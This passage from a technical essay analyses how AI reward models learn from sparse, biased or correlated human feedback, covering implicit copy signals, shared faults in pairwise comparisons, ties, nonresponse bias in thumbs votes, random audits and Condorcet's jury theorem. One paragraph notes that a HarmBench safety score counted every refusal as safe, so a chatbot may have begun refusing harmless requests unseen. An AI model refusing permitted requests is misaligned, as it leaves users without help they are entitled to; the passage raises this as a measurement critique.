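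The formula assumes that, for a given prompt and reply, whether a user acts is independent of whether they like the reply. That fails if, for example, satisfied users are more likely to act than dissatisfied ones. Wang and colleagues also assume that every copy signals approval, which ignores accidental clicks and people who copy an answer to complain about it.

Copies reveal only the product q × t. An 18% copy rate could mean that 90% of users like a reply and 20% of those users copy it, or that 20% like it and 90% of those copy it. The formulas treat q and t alike, so swapping the two networks' outputs would fit the log equally well. Wang and colleagues prove that their training objective is unbiased if the estimated chances in step 3 are already correct, but the proof does not show that copies alone can make them correct. Something else, such as the networks' starting values, has to determine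 which network measures liking.

They tested the method on three public datasets that already contained ratings, and simulated the copies. Their main measure was R², the share of the variation in the true labels that the predictions explain:

| Dataset | Silence counted as dislike | Best existing method | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer (helpfulness) | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| UltraFeedback (overall score) | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
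| PKU-SafeRLHF (severity of harm) | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

Existing methods already achieved most of the improvement over counting silence as dislike, and ImplicitRM added another 0.03 to 0.05. Treating silence correctly mattered most when feedback was rare. On UltraFeedback, ImplicitRM led the method that counts silence as dislike by about 0.65 when a tenth of the liked replies were copied, and by about 0.10 when nine tenths were.

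The simulation was an easier test than a real log would be. The chance of acting depended on whether the simulated user liked the reply, and the researchers then hid positive feedback at random to reach the copy rate they wanted. Simulated users were therefore no more likely to copy a good factual answer than a good conversational reply, although the method was designed to handle that difference. Performance fell when the researchers froze the network that estimates t, from 0.79 to 0.65 on PKU-SafeRLHF. They take this as evidence that users' readiness to act varies, but freezing the network at a wrong value could also cause such a drop.

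Wang and colleagues then used the reward models to train two chatbots to be safer. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, one chatbot's safety score was 0.84 with the crude reward model, 0.91 with the best rival, and 0.93 with ImplicitRM. Another language model judged the responses and counted any refusal as safe, so the scores do not show whether the chatbot also began refusing harmless requests.

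### Answers that share a fault

When people compare answers, the comparison may be one-sided even though they can vote either way. Suppose a parent asks how much of a medicine to give a child, and two answers both state the adult dose. Without the error, their Bradley–Terry scores would be 3 and 2. The error lowers each by 5, to −2 and −3. Because Bradley–Terry scores are only relative, the shared error cancels out:

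σ((r_a + c) − (r_b + c)) = σ(r_a − r_b)

The first answer gets 73% of the votes with or without the error, so even a million votes between these two answers would contain no information about the dose.

The constant c can also differ from prompt to prompt, because voters normally compare replies to the same prompt. A reward model could add 10 to every reply about medicine and subtract 10 from every reply about cooking without changing any of its predictions about these votes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, concludes that a reward model trained on comparisons does not measure replies on an absolute scale. Developers should therefore be wary of treating a high score as proof that a reply is good.

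Comparisons can reveal the fault once some answers lack it. If a third answer gives the right dose and has a score of 2, the answer with a score of −2 should beat it in only about 2% of votes. But only comparisons that pair a right dose with a wrong one provide this evidence. If 1% of 10,000 comparisons do, only 100 votes bear on the dose.

The options also have to differ in the right way. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that if every rejected reply is obviously bad, a reward model may learn crude preferences about format or refusals but nothing about subtle truthfulness. Too little contrast may be the more common problem. Experiments in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) suggest that two replies drawn at random for the same prompt are often very similar, and that reward models improve when annotators also compare replies to different prompts.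 Such comparisons would link scores for replies about medicine to scores for replies about cooking, but they couldn't expose a fault that all the replies share.

A separate good-or-bad vote on each answer supplies the missing reference point. If an answer with score r gets a "good" vote with probability σ(r), a score of 3 predicts 95% approval and a score of −2 predicts 12%. Adding 5 to every score now changes the predicted approval.

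The extra vote still misses faults that voters like, such as flattery, and faults they can't see. For example, if nine parents in ten don't know the correct dose, most will call both answers good. People who have only seen weak answers may also call the best of them good, so their standard can drift with the quality of what they see.

### Shifts in training and outputs that nobody sees

Adding a constant to both rewards also leaves the loss unchanged when developers train a model directly on pairs. *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2025) shows how this happens in DPO, which rewards a reply for becoming more probable than it was before training. Suppose training makes the chosen reply 10 times less likely and the rejected reply 100 times less likely. The difference in reward is the same as if the chosen reply had become 10 times more likely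 and the rejected one had not changed, so DPO gives both outcomes the same loss. In the first case, the probability that both replies lost has gone to replies that nobody compared.

When Guo and colleagues trained a model with 6.9 billion parameters in this way, its replies became much longer and another model rated them worse. They propose a method called PRO, which adds a reference point by grouping all the unjudged replies into one combined reply, whose probability is 1 minus the total probability of the judged ones. Training then has to compare the judged replies with everything else the model might write. Any single long reply is so improbable that the combined reply's probability stays very close to 1, so in practice the program sets the combined reply's reward to zero.

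A system can also create one-sided options by deciding which outputs people see. *Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story* (Jiang, Jiang and Pacchiano, 2020) studies models that receive outcome data only for the cases they accept. Its main example is a bank that learns whether applicants will repay only if it lends to them. Similarly, a platform that shows AI-written drafts only when it predicts approval gets no feedback on the drafts it withholds.

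Suppose the platform requires a predicted approval of at least 50%, and 52% of readers would approve of drafts on some new topic. If it first shows the drafts to 25 people, there is a 42% chance that at most 12 will approve. If that happens, the platform stops showing drafts on that topic, so it receives no more votes that could reveal the error. Votes on other topics won't help if those topics have nothing in common with this one. Jiang and colleagues prove a similar result, that a model which always acts on its current best estimate can make the same error forever, and its total loss keeps growing.

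Their remedy is to accept a case when the estimate plus a margin for uncertainty exceeds the cutoff. The margin shrinks as evidence accumulates. This is the reverse of ranking by the Wilson lower bound, which holds a new output back until it has enough votes. According to their analysis, reducing the average loss to a small value ε takes on the order of 1/ε² rounds with the margin, compared with about 1/ε³ for a model that accepts everything at first and then stops learning. However, the margin also exposes people to some outputs that turn out to be bad, which a platform might accept for film recommendations but perhaps not for medical advice.

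### Training with almost no approvals or almost no complaints

Guo and colleagues also tested what happens when nearly all the votes of one kind are missing. They took about 170,000 pairs of replies from a public Anthropic dataset and labelled each chosen reply desired and each rejected reply undesired. They then discarded 99% of one kind, leaving about 1,700 examples of it, and weighted those examples more heavily in the loss so that both kinds had equal total weight.

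They trained the 6.9-billion-parameter model with KTO and with the version of PRO for single votes, PRO-B. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, then compared the trained model's replies with the preferred replies in the dataset. The percentages are shares of comparisons won, and α sets how strongly PRO-B holds the model to its starting point:

| Method | 1% of desired replies kept | 1% of undesired replies kept |
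|---|---|---|
| KTO | 22.56% | 48.33% |
| PRO-B, usual setting (α = 2.5) | 5.57% | 48.87% |
| PRO-B, α = 10 | 35.24% | 50.64% |
| PRO-B, α = 17.5 | 57.21% | 47.83% |
| PRO-B, α = 25 | 52.02% | 47.94% |

With all the data, PRO-B won 53.37%, so losing almost all the complaints lowered its win rate by a few points. Losing almost all the approvals made both methods fail at their usual settings, and the models wrote repetitive, meaningless text.

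A likely reason is that approvals and complaints constrain a model differently. An approval identifies a reply that should become more probable. A complaint identifies one that should become less probable, and because the probabilities of all possible replies must add up to 1, other replies must then gain probability. The complaint doesn't show which ones should, and most possible strings of words are nonsense. With 170,000 complaints and 1,700 approvals, training pushes the model away from many replies and gives it few examples to move towards. Reweighting increases the influence of the 1,700 approvals without making them more varied.

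Guo and colleagues conclude that unlearning undesired replies is harder than learning desired ones, and they suspect that the models moved too far from their starting point for the amount of data available. The effect of α supports their suspicion. In KTO and PRO-B, developers usually adjust the constant β to control how far the model moves, but raising β by factors of 10 and 100 did not fix either method. In PRO-B, β controls how quickly the pull towards the starting point builds up, while α sets its maximum strength. If that maximum is low, a heavily weighted example can overpower the pull, however quickly it builds up.

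The 57.21% figure should be treated with some caution. KTO has no equivalent of α, so the table compares a method with an extra setting to one without it. The value of α that worked was also far from the usual one, and a developer with few approvals would need some other measure of quality to find it. The claim that PRO copes with extreme imbalance holds only when α is tuned.

Jindal, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization*, found the same asymmetry in a diffusion language model, which fills in a whole passage gradually instead of writing from left to right. They trained it with a variant of KTO and gave desirable and undesirable examples equal total weight. Removing the desirable ones hurt the model much more than removing the undesirable ones, which they attribute to KTO's greater sensitivity to gains.

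Their data suggest a simpler partial explanation. In comparisons with the untrained model's replies, the desirable examples won 70.1% and the undesirable ones won 47.3%. The undesirable examples were about as good as what the model already wrote, so it had little to gain from learning to avoid them. Labels made by splitting preference pairs often have this weakness. Real complaints about useless answers might teach the model more.

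Neither experiment exactly reproduces a missing button, because the researchers deleted votes at random and kept correct labels on the rest. When a product has only a like button, the people who would have complained are still in the log, mixed in with everyone else who stayed silent.

### Forced choices between close answers

A voter who sees no difference between two answers cannot say so if the only options are "A is better" and "B is better". The loss depends on how undecided voters choose.

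Suppose 60% of people prefer A and 40% see no difference. If everyone must choose and the undecided pick at random, A gets 80% of the votes. If people can declare a tie, and each tie counts as half a vote for A, its share is still 80%. Forcing a choice adds noise here but no bias. The variance of a single vote is 0.16 with a forced choice and 0.06 with ties, so 100 votes with a tie option are as precise as about 267 without one.

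Forcing undecided voters to choose can add bias as well as noise, because they may not choose at random. Suppose 300 people prefer A, 300 prefer B and 400 see no difference, but 70% of the undecided people click A because it is longer. A then wins by 580 to 420, although the people with a preference were evenly split.

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, work out the theory for the case without bias. They give each vote a value Z between 0 and 1, with 1 for "A is better", 0.5 for a tie and 0 for "B is better", and train the reward model to minimise the sum of:

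−Z log σ(r_a − r_b) − (1 − Z) log σ(r_b − r_a)

For Z = 1 or 0, this is the usual Bradley–Terry loss. For a tie, it is lowest when the two scores are equal, so ties pull scores together. Finer grades work the same way, with "slightly better" as a value between 0.5 and 1.

The theory's one assumption is that, for any pair of answers, the average value of Z equals the share of the population that prefers A. Liu and colleagues prove that graded votes are never worse than binary ones by a standard measure of how easily a model can fit random noise. The idea behind the proof is that a coin toss can turn a tie into a forced choice, but the tie can't be recovered from the result.

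Francis Galton's 1907 report is offered as support for the assumption that undecided voters cancel one another out. In it, 787 people guessed the weight of an ox, and their average was 1,197 pounds when the true weight was 1,198. The analogy applies to errors scattered in both directions, so it doesn't support the assumption when undecided voters all lean towards longer answers.

The researchers used a large reward model to estimate the probability that one reply was better than another, then generated binary votes and votes with ties from those probabilities. They trained two small reward models on each kind of vote and tested them on RewardBench, a separate collection of comparisons. Allowing ties raised accuracy from 76.7% to 80.2% for one model and from 82.4% to 85.8% for the other, while a five-level scale added at most another point. On held-out examples from the original dataset, the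 differences were well under one point. The simulated votes satisfied the assumption by design, so these gains show how much ties help when voters behave as the theory requires.

In another test, Liu and colleagues kept the number of examples at 32,768 and changed the share of ties. They conclude that some ties help. On the original dataset, training on any mixture of ties and clear preferences did give higher accuracy than training without ties. But neither model showed a steady trend on RewardBench, where one scored 83.2% with no ties, 84.9% with a quarter ties and 82.4% with three quarters. Both models failed when trained only on ties, because giving every reply the same score fits such data perfectly.

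The clearer benefit was in the models' confidence. This was measured with a loss that compares each model's predicted probabilities with those of the large reward model and punishes confident mistakes. Without ties, the loss was 1.04 for one model and 6.48 for the other. When a quarter of the comparisons were ties, it was 0.33 and 0.60. A model trained only on winners and losers tends to predict a large difference for every pair.

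Meta's Llama 3 team, like the early Anthropic project with its eight-point scale, collected finer judgements than it used. Liu and colleagues report that annotators rated the preferred reply as significantly better, better, slightly better or marginally better. For training, the team merged the top two grades and discarded comparisons with the lower two. Dropping close calls can exaggerate the differences that remain. If 300 people choose A, 200 choose B and 500 declare a tie, A's share is 60% without the ties and 55% with each tie split in half. Counting the ties this way reduces the gap in Bradley–Terry scores from 0.41 to 0.20.

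Finer grades create a problem because somebody has to decide how strong a preference "slightly better" represents. Liu and colleagues suggest telling annotators that it means 75% of the population would prefer the reply, but they used 80% in their experiments. With such an instruction, annotators also have to estimate what others think instead of reporting what they think themselves.

An alternative is to keep ties as a separate outcome and extend the Bradley–Terry model to predict them. In one version, which dates from 1967, a constant λ of at least 1 sets how common ties are:

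P(a beats b) = e^(r_a) / (e^(r_a) + λe^(r_b))

If two answers have equal scores and λ = 2, each wins a third of the time and they tie the other third. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) reports benefits from a model of this type, but its experiments had no human-labelled ties to train on. Liu and colleagues object that the extra constant needs tuning, and that a reward model only has to rank answers, not predict how often people will call them equal.

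Neither approach detects a fault that both answers share. Adding the same constant to r_a and r_b leaves the probability of a tie unchanged, so two excellent answers can tie as easily as two dangerous ones. Voters need a "both bad" option to report a shared fault, and the operator has to keep those votes separate from ties. If a ranking counts "both bad" as half a win for each side, it treats the parent who noticed that both answers gave the adult dose the same as someone who liked both answers equally.

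## How far do the votes cast misrepresent the users who stay silent?

Most users who can upvote or downvote an output do neither. The share of upvotes among the votes cast matches the share of good outputs only if users are as likely to vote on a good output as on a bad one.

Let q be the true share of good outputs, and assume for now that everyone who votes judges correctly. Let r₊ be the response rate on good outputs and r₋ the response rate on bad ones. Out of N outputs, the good ones bring in qNr₊ upvotes and the bad ones bring in (1 − q)Nr₋ downvotes, so N cancels and the expected share of upvotes is:

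qr₊ / (qr₊ + (1 − q)r₋) = q / (q + k(1 − q)), where k = r₋ / r₊

Suppose an assistant writes 10,000 replies, of which 8,000 are good. Users vote on 0.5% of the good replies and 5% of the bad ones, so k, the ratio of the two rates, is 10. The operator receives 40 upvotes and 100 downvotes, so only 29% of the votes are upvotes even though 80% of the replies are good. With a hundred times as much traffic, the counts become 4,000 and 10,000. The standard error falls from 3.8 percentage points to 0.4, but the share of upvotes is still 29%. The share also stays the same if everyone votes twice as often, because doubling both rates leaves k unchanged.

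The share of upvotes depends on k as follows:

| k | 80% of outputs are good | 50% of outputs are good |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98% | 91% |
| 0.5 | 89% | 67% |
| 1 | 80% | 50% |
| 2.5 | 62% | 29% |
| 10 | 29% | 9% |

When k is below 1, the votes overstate how satisfied users are. This could happen if dissatisfied users close the window without voting while satisfied ones stay and press thumbs-up. A product with only a like button is the extreme case, with k = 0 and 100% approval at any level of quality.

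Suppose dissatisfied users are k times as likely to vote as satisfied ones. If k is the same for two systems, the better one still gets the higher share of upvotes, so votes can rank systems correctly while misstating how good each one is. But k can change between versions. If a redesign lowers the share of satisfied users from 80% to 75% but cuts k from 10 to 5 by making the thumbs-up button easier to find, the share of upvotes rises from 29% to 38%.

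### How many people vote, and in which direction

Google's internal coding assistant, Cider Chat, has thumbs buttons on every reply. *Reading Between the Lines* analyses nine weeks of the assistant's logs from 2025, covering 372 developers who had each made more than ten requests. They rated about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. About 2% of their conversations contained any rating.

Users of Asta, a set of AI tools for scientific research, also gave little feedback, rating fewer than 2% of the reports it wrote, according to *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026). The researchers measured success by clicks on links instead. Users clicked links in at least 15% of the reports from one tool, and those who did were more likely to return than those who pressed thumbs-up.

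Because k compares the response rate for good outputs with the rate for bad ones, a low overall response rate does not reveal it. Written messages give some indication of its direction. In the Google logs, a language model classified about 7% of turns as negative and 1% as positive. The researchers suggest that users often have to explain what was wrong to get a better answer, but don't need to praise a good one. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) found positive feedback in only 1.25% of user messages and notes that users often end the conversation once satisfied. The 17 people who told Cooper and Zafiroglu that they gave no feedback because they were content fit the same pattern.

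This evidence suggests that k is above 1 for written feedback but doesn't show how far above. The expected ratio of negative to positive votes is k(1 − q)/q. If the classifications were correct, a ratio of 7 to 1 would mean k = 7 with half the replies good and k = 28 with 80% good.

Votes can also lean positive. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reported on an early Meta chatbot that adults in the United States could try on a public website. Users liked 4.0% of the larger version's 9,197 messages and disliked about 3.0%, so 57% of the votes were positive. Satisfied users were more likely to vote than dissatisfied ones (k below 1) only if fewer than 57% of the messages were good. If 80% were good, dissatisfied users were about three times as likely to vote (k of about 3).

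Shuster and colleagues also tested the assumption that voters judge correctly. Paid crowdworkers judged messages from the smaller version that users had already voted on, and agreed with 70% of the likes and 79% of the dislikes. The gap means little, because the researchers recorded a dislike whenever any one of three crowdworkers disliked a message, which made it harder to agree with a like. Estimating k would have required the crowdworkers' judgements of the messages without votes.

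Votes on Claude have a similar problem. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied trends in more than 500,000 rated interactions from late 2024 to late 2025, using rated interactions because Anthropic keeps them for longer than ordinary ones. They warn that users chose to give these ratings, so the data differ from general traffic and may over-represent problematic interactions.

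They also warn that the mix of people giving feedback may have changed during the year. As models improve, complaints about basic failures may become rarer, which would increase the share of everything else. Suppose 80 of every 100 votes concern faulty code and 20 concern personal advice. If better code reduces the 80 to 30, personal advice rises from 20% to 40% of the votes, even though the advice hasn't changed.

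*Working with AI* (2025), a Microsoft study of how people use Bing Copilot, sampled about 100,000 conversations at random from all US traffic and another 100,000 from those with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers expected strong selection bias in the rated sample, so they based most of the study on the random one and used the rated one only to compare users' reactions to different activities. Those comparisons still depend on k being similar across activities.

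### Reweighting the votes

Survey researchers have the same problem when some people are more likely to answer than others. A standard solution is to weight each answer by 1 divided by that person's probability of answering. In the example with 40 upvotes and 100 downvotes, each upvote would count as 1/0.005 = 200 replies and each downvote as 1/0.05 = 20. The weighted totals are 8,000 and 2,000, which gives the correct 80%.

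An operator can't normally do this, because calculating the response rates on good and bad replies requires knowing how many replies were good. The log does show the response rate for each topic. Suppose 8,000 conversations are about writing and 2,000 are about coding:

| Topic | Conversations | Votes | Upvotes | Share of upvotes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 8,000 | 80 | 72 | 90% |
| Coding | 2,000 | 200 | 80 | 40% |

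Upvotes make up 152 of the 280 votes, or 54%, because coding supplies most of the votes but only a fifth of the traffic. Weighting each topic by its share of conversations gives 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80%. Weighting each writing vote by 100 and each coding vote by 10 gives the same result.

This corrects for the mix of topics, but it assumes that within each topic, people are as likely to vote on good replies as on bad ones. If they were ten times as likely to vote on bad ones, the true shares of good replies would be 99% for writing and 87% for coding, and the overall figure would be about 97%. Using finer topics helps only if it also separates people who are likely to vote from those who aren't.

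### Estimating the response rates as well

Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, try to correct for differences within topics too. They work at the technology company Cisco and describe their system as three "agents", which are programs that run one after another:

1. The first program converts each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups similar prompts into topics.
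2. The second estimates three quantities for every topic: the share of good replies, the response rate on good replies and the value of k. It uses a Bayesian model, which starts with a range of plausible values for each quantity, called a prior, and adjusts it to fit the votes. The model is hierarchical, meaning that topics share information, so the estimate for a topic with few votes moves towards the average of all topics.
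3. The third averages the quality estimates, weighting each topic by its share of the traffic, and reports a range of uncertainty.

The difficulty is that each topic has three unknown quantities but only two useful counts, its upvotes and its downvotes. The 40 upvotes and 100 downvotes from the earlier example fit all of these explanations exactly:

| Share of good replies | Response rate on good replies | Response rate on bad replies | k |
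|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.0% | 1.1% | 0.28 |
| 29% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1 |
| 50% | 0.8% | 2.0% | 2.5 |
| 80% | 0.5% | 5.0% | 10 |
| 95% | 0.4% | 20% | 47.5 |

More votes would give more precise upvote and downvote rates, but every row would still fit them. Checking which model best predicts the votes doesn't solve the problem either. In one of Morandi and Viswanathan's comparisons, two models predicted the vote counts almost equally well, but their estimates of quality were off by 26 and 8 percentage points.

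Narrowing the possibilities requires information beyond the votes. Morandi and Viswanathan use prior knowledge of the feedback channel. Their informed model starts by assuming a response rate of around 7% on good replies (typically 4% to 11%) and a k of around 2.5 (typically 1.4 to 4.6). It makes no strong assumption about the share of good replies.

They tested the method on UltraFeedback, a public collection of prompts, each with four AI-written replies scored by GPT-4. They drew 5,000 prompts and counted a reply as good if it scored at least 7 out of 10, as 62.5% of the 20,000 replies did. The grouping program found 18 topics and discarded the prompts that fitted none of them, which removed 49% of the replies. A similar loss in a real product would leave much of the traffic out of the estimate.

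The researchers then simulated the voters. They gave each topic a random response rate between 2% and 12% for good replies and a random k between 1 and a chosen maximum. Everyone who voted agreed with GPT-4, so the only distortion was in who voted. With a maximum k of 10, the simulated users voted on 16.7% of replies, almost 30 times the rate in the Google logs.

The table shows how far each estimate was from the true share of good replies, in percentage points:

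| Maximum k | Raw share of upvotes | Reweighted by topic | Bayesian model with vague priors | Bayesian model with informed priors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 10.9 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 18.0 | 11.8 | 24.1 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 36.3 | 24.6 | 33.0 | 7.7 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 31.2 | 35.9 | 12.9 |

Topic reweighting was almost perfect when people voted on good and bad replies at the same rate within each topic, and poor otherwise. The model with vague priors had the right structure but lacked the information needed to distinguish between the possible explanations. Informed priors greatly improved the estimate when k varied, but made it much worse than the raw share when k was 1 everywhere, because the model corrected for a bias that wasn't there. The paper's abstract omits this weakness and gives the raw share's error across the whole range as 25 to 43 points, although the paper's own results start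 at 2.5.

The informed model's intervals at least reflect how uncertain its estimates are. With a maximum k of 10, it estimated that 55% of replies were good, with a 95% interval from 38% to 72%. In 50 repeated simulations with new response rates, the interval contained the true value every time, but it was typically 40 points wide. An operator could not tell from such an interval whether most replies were good.

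The simulation also favoured the informed priors. The assumed response rate of 7% is the midpoint of the range from which the simulator drew its rates, and Morandi and Viswanathan state that they calibrated it for the simulator. The test therefore shows that the method works reasonably well for an operator who already knows roughly how users behave.

For a real product, they propose estimating the priors from the feedback dashboard. The dashboard shows upvotes per reply, which is the response rate on good replies multiplied by the unknown share of good replies. To separate the two, they assume half the replies are good, so the response rate on good replies is twice the upvote rate, and k is the number of downvotes divided by the number of upvotes.

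For the assistant with 40 upvotes and 100 downvotes, this gives a response rate of 0.8% and a k of 2.5. These values match the 50% row in the table of possible explanations, so the calculation has only reproduced its assumption of a 50% share. The true share in the example was 80%. Morandi and Viswanathan deny that the procedure is circular, arguing that the priors are wide enough to cover any true share between 30% and 70%. In this example, however, the true k of 10 is more than two standard deviations from the centre of the prior.

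In their most striking example, a production system, estimated quality was 34% from the feedback and 83% after correction. A single k would have to be about 9.5 to explain the whole difference, which is possible. But 83% is well outside 30% to 70%, a range they call wider than is reasonable for any commercial product.

The source of the figure is also weak. Morandi and Viswanathan attribute it to Gupta and Morandi (2025), *Bias-Corrected Multi-Agent User Feedback Analysis System for LLM Performance Optimization*, so the two works share an author. The earlier work is a defensive publication, which inventors release to stop others from patenting an idea. Morandi and Viswanathan say it contains no public, reproducible validation, and they leave a test on labelled production data to future work. The 83% is best treated as an unverified claim by the method's developers.

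### Judging a random sample

An operator can estimate the share of good replies by drawing replies at random from the full log and having people judge each one, whether or not a user reacted to it. If they judge 320 of 400 sampled replies to be good, the estimate is 80%, with a margin of about 4 points either way. The dashboard already gives the ratio of downvotes to upvotes, 2.5 in the example, so k = 2.5 × 0.8/0.2 = 10. With the margin of error, k is between about 8 and 13.

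Judging even a very small random sample of replies can be as precise as the statistical correction. In the simulated system, where 62.5% of replies were good, a sample of about 23 would give an interval roughly 40 points wide, the same as the informed model's.

Morandi and Viswanathan recommend checking their estimate against a small "anchor set" of replies that people have judged. If the operator draws that set at random and the judges are reliable, the average judgement is already an unbiased estimate of overall quality. Their model might still help estimate quality on topics with too few replies in the sample.

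Once k is known, the operator can convert any later share of upvotes s into an estimate of quality with q = ks / (1 − s + ks), but only while k stays the same. In the earlier example, a redesign lowered k to 5. An operator still using k = 10 would convert the new 38% share into a quality of 86%, when the true figure had fallen to 75%. A change to the buttons, the users or the kinds of mistakes the model makes is therefore a good reason to repeat the audit.

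A random audit is little help in judging whether the voters are right, because at a response rate of 1.4%, only about 6 of the 400 replies would have a vote. To check the votes, the operator needs a separate sample of replies that users rated, like the one Shuster and colleagues gave to crowdworkers.

The judges also have to be able to see what the operator wants to measure. An expert can check whether code runs, but often can't tell whether an answer met the user's needs. To measure that, the operator can ask a random sample of users and try to get nearly all of them to reply. *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026) describes a trial in which a small group was asked to rate every completed analysis. The participants submitted 96 ratings for 111 conversations (86.5%). One analysis could take several conversations, so the true response rate may have been higher.

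At a response rate of 86.5%, the silent cases can't change the result much. If 80% of the ratings were favourable, between 69% and 83% of all cases would be favourable, whatever the missing ratings would have been. With a response rate of 1%, the range would run from about 1% to almost 100%. These participants had agreed to take part in a trial, however, so few public products could expect a response rate of 86.5%.

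An audit also means examining the conversations of people who never chose to send feedback. To limit the intrusion, Sharma and colleagues had language models classify a random sample of 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025, and they viewed no user's data without permission. Automated classification makes very large samples possible, but it can add its own bias. The researchers therefore compared the automated ratings with human ratings on a separate test set, and more than 95% were within one level of the human rating on a four-level severity scale.

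## How much are a thousand votes worth when voters make the same mistakes?

Even if every user voted, which would remove the bias from missing votes, the result could still be misleading because people often make the same mistakes. They read the same articles, have the same gaps in knowledge and trust the same confident prose.

The classic argument for trusting a large number of votes is the jury theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose an odd number of voters, n, must decide whether an answer is correct, and the majority verdict counts. The theorem has two conditions:

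- **Competence:** each voter is right with the same probability p, which is above 1/2.
- **Independence:** one voter's mistake makes another voter's mistake neither more nor less likely.

If both hold, the majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as n grows. The exact chance adds up every way in which more than half the voters can be right:

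P(majority right) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for k from (n + 1)/2 to n

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of n. If each voter is independently right 60% of the time, a majority of 11 is right 75% of the time and a majority of 101 is right 98% of the time. With 1,001 voters, the chance of a wrong majority is below one in a billion.

The voters need not be equally competent. Arrhenius and Markström (2024), in *More, better or different?*, explain that the probability of a correct majority still approaches 1 as the group grows if the voters' average competence stays a fixed distance above 1/2. But if p is 0.4, that probability approaches 0, and a majority of 101 voters is wrong 98% of the time.

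In *On the Probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, Romaniega Sancho (2021) imagines drawing each voter's competence separately from a distribution centred on 1/2. Many voters then beat chance, but there is zero probability that the majority becomes almost certain to be right as voters are added, because the surplus of good voters over bad ones grows no faster than the random noise in their votes. If the centre is below 1/2, the majority can almost surely end up wrong. The result depends on drawing the competences separately. If all voters shared one unknown competence, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the theorem would hold half the time. The argument is a good reason to test voters on answers whose quality is known rather than assume they are competent, but it doesn't show that real crowds are incompetent.

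### The effective number of votes

To see what happens without independence, let Xᵢ be 1 if voter i is right and 0 if not. Each Xᵢ has variance p(1 − p). Let ρ be the average correlation between two voters, measured over many outputs. The variance of the number of right votes is the sum of n individual variances and n(n − 1) covariances, each averaging ρp(1 − p). Dividing by n² gives the variance of the share of right votes:

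Var(share) = [p(1 − p) / n] × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

For independent votes, the second bracket is 1. To find how many independent votes would give the same variance, set the expression equal to p(1 − p) / n_eff:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

This is the effective number of votes. As n grows, it approaches a ceiling of 1/ρ:

| Correlation ρ | 100 votes | 1,000 votes | 10,000 votes | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
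| 0 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | None |
| 0.01 | 50 | 91 | 99 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 17 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A correlation of 0.01 between votes has little effect on any one pair. If voters are right 60% of the time, learning that one voter was right raises the chance that another was right to 60.4%, and learning that the first was wrong lowers it to 59.4%. But 1,000 voters form almost half a million pairs, and the effect adds up across them, so the 1,000 votes are worth only as much as 91 independent ones.

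The Wilson lower bound, which is used to rank outputs cautiously when they have few votes, assumes that votes are independent. For an answer with 850 helpful votes out of 1,000, it gives 0.83. If the correlation between votes is 0.05, the formula should use about 20 votes instead of 1,000, and the bound falls to 0.64.

The effective number of votes also grows faster when new voters come from new communities. Suppose 1,000 voters belong to 20 communities of 50, with a correlation of 0.5 inside each community and none between them. Their votes are worth about 39 independent ones. Adding 9,000 voters from 180 new communities of the same size raises this to about 392, but adding 9,000 to the existing 20 communities raises it only to about 40.

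### When more votes make a wrong verdict more certain

The effective number measures precision, not whether the majority is right. Suppose an assistant gives a fluent but false answer that misleads 60% of voters. Even if they vote privately and independently, the majority accepts the answer 75% of the time with 11 voters and 98% of the time with 101, and is practically certain to accept it with 1,001.

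Two invented assistants show why correlation alone cannot reveal this problem. Voters judge Assistant A's outputs with varying success: 76% of them are right about half of the outputs, and 52% are right about the other half. For Assistant B, 70% of voters are right about four outputs in five, but the fifth is a fluent falsehood that only 40% judge correctly. In both cases, voters are right 64% of the time on average, the correlation is 0.0625, and the effective number of votes cannot exceed 16. The majorities nevertheless behave differently:

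| Votes per output | Majority right about A's outputs | Majority right about B's outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 64% |
| 101 | 83% | 80% |
| 1,001 | 95% | 80% |
| 10,001 | Almost 100% | 80% |

The share of right votes varies across Assistant A's outputs but never falls below half, so with enough votes the majority judges every output correctly. On Assistant B's fluent falsehoods, the share is always below half, so adding votes cannot correct those verdicts.

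*Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (Braha and de Aguiar, 2026) summarises a 1993 model with this structure by the political scientist Krishna Ladha. Votes are independent once a common factor, such as a shared source of information, is fixed, but that factor varies from case to case. In the example, the common factor is how easily people can judge the output. When there are very many voters, the majority can be relied on to be right only in cases where the factor makes voters more likely to be right than wrong.

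A majority of correlated voters can even be more accurate than a majority of independent voters with the same individual accuracy. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) gives a counterexample in which all three advisers are right 50% of the time, exactly two are right 30% of the time, and none is right 20% of the time. Each adviser is right 70% of the time and their correlation is about 0.52, but the majority is right 80% of the time, compared with 78.4% for independent advisers. Kaniovski (2008) proved that, in one model, enlarging a positively correlated jury can reduce its accuracy until it reaches a certain size and improve it after that. He also found a family of vote distributions in which correlation has no effect on accuracy.

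### Guarantees for correlated voters

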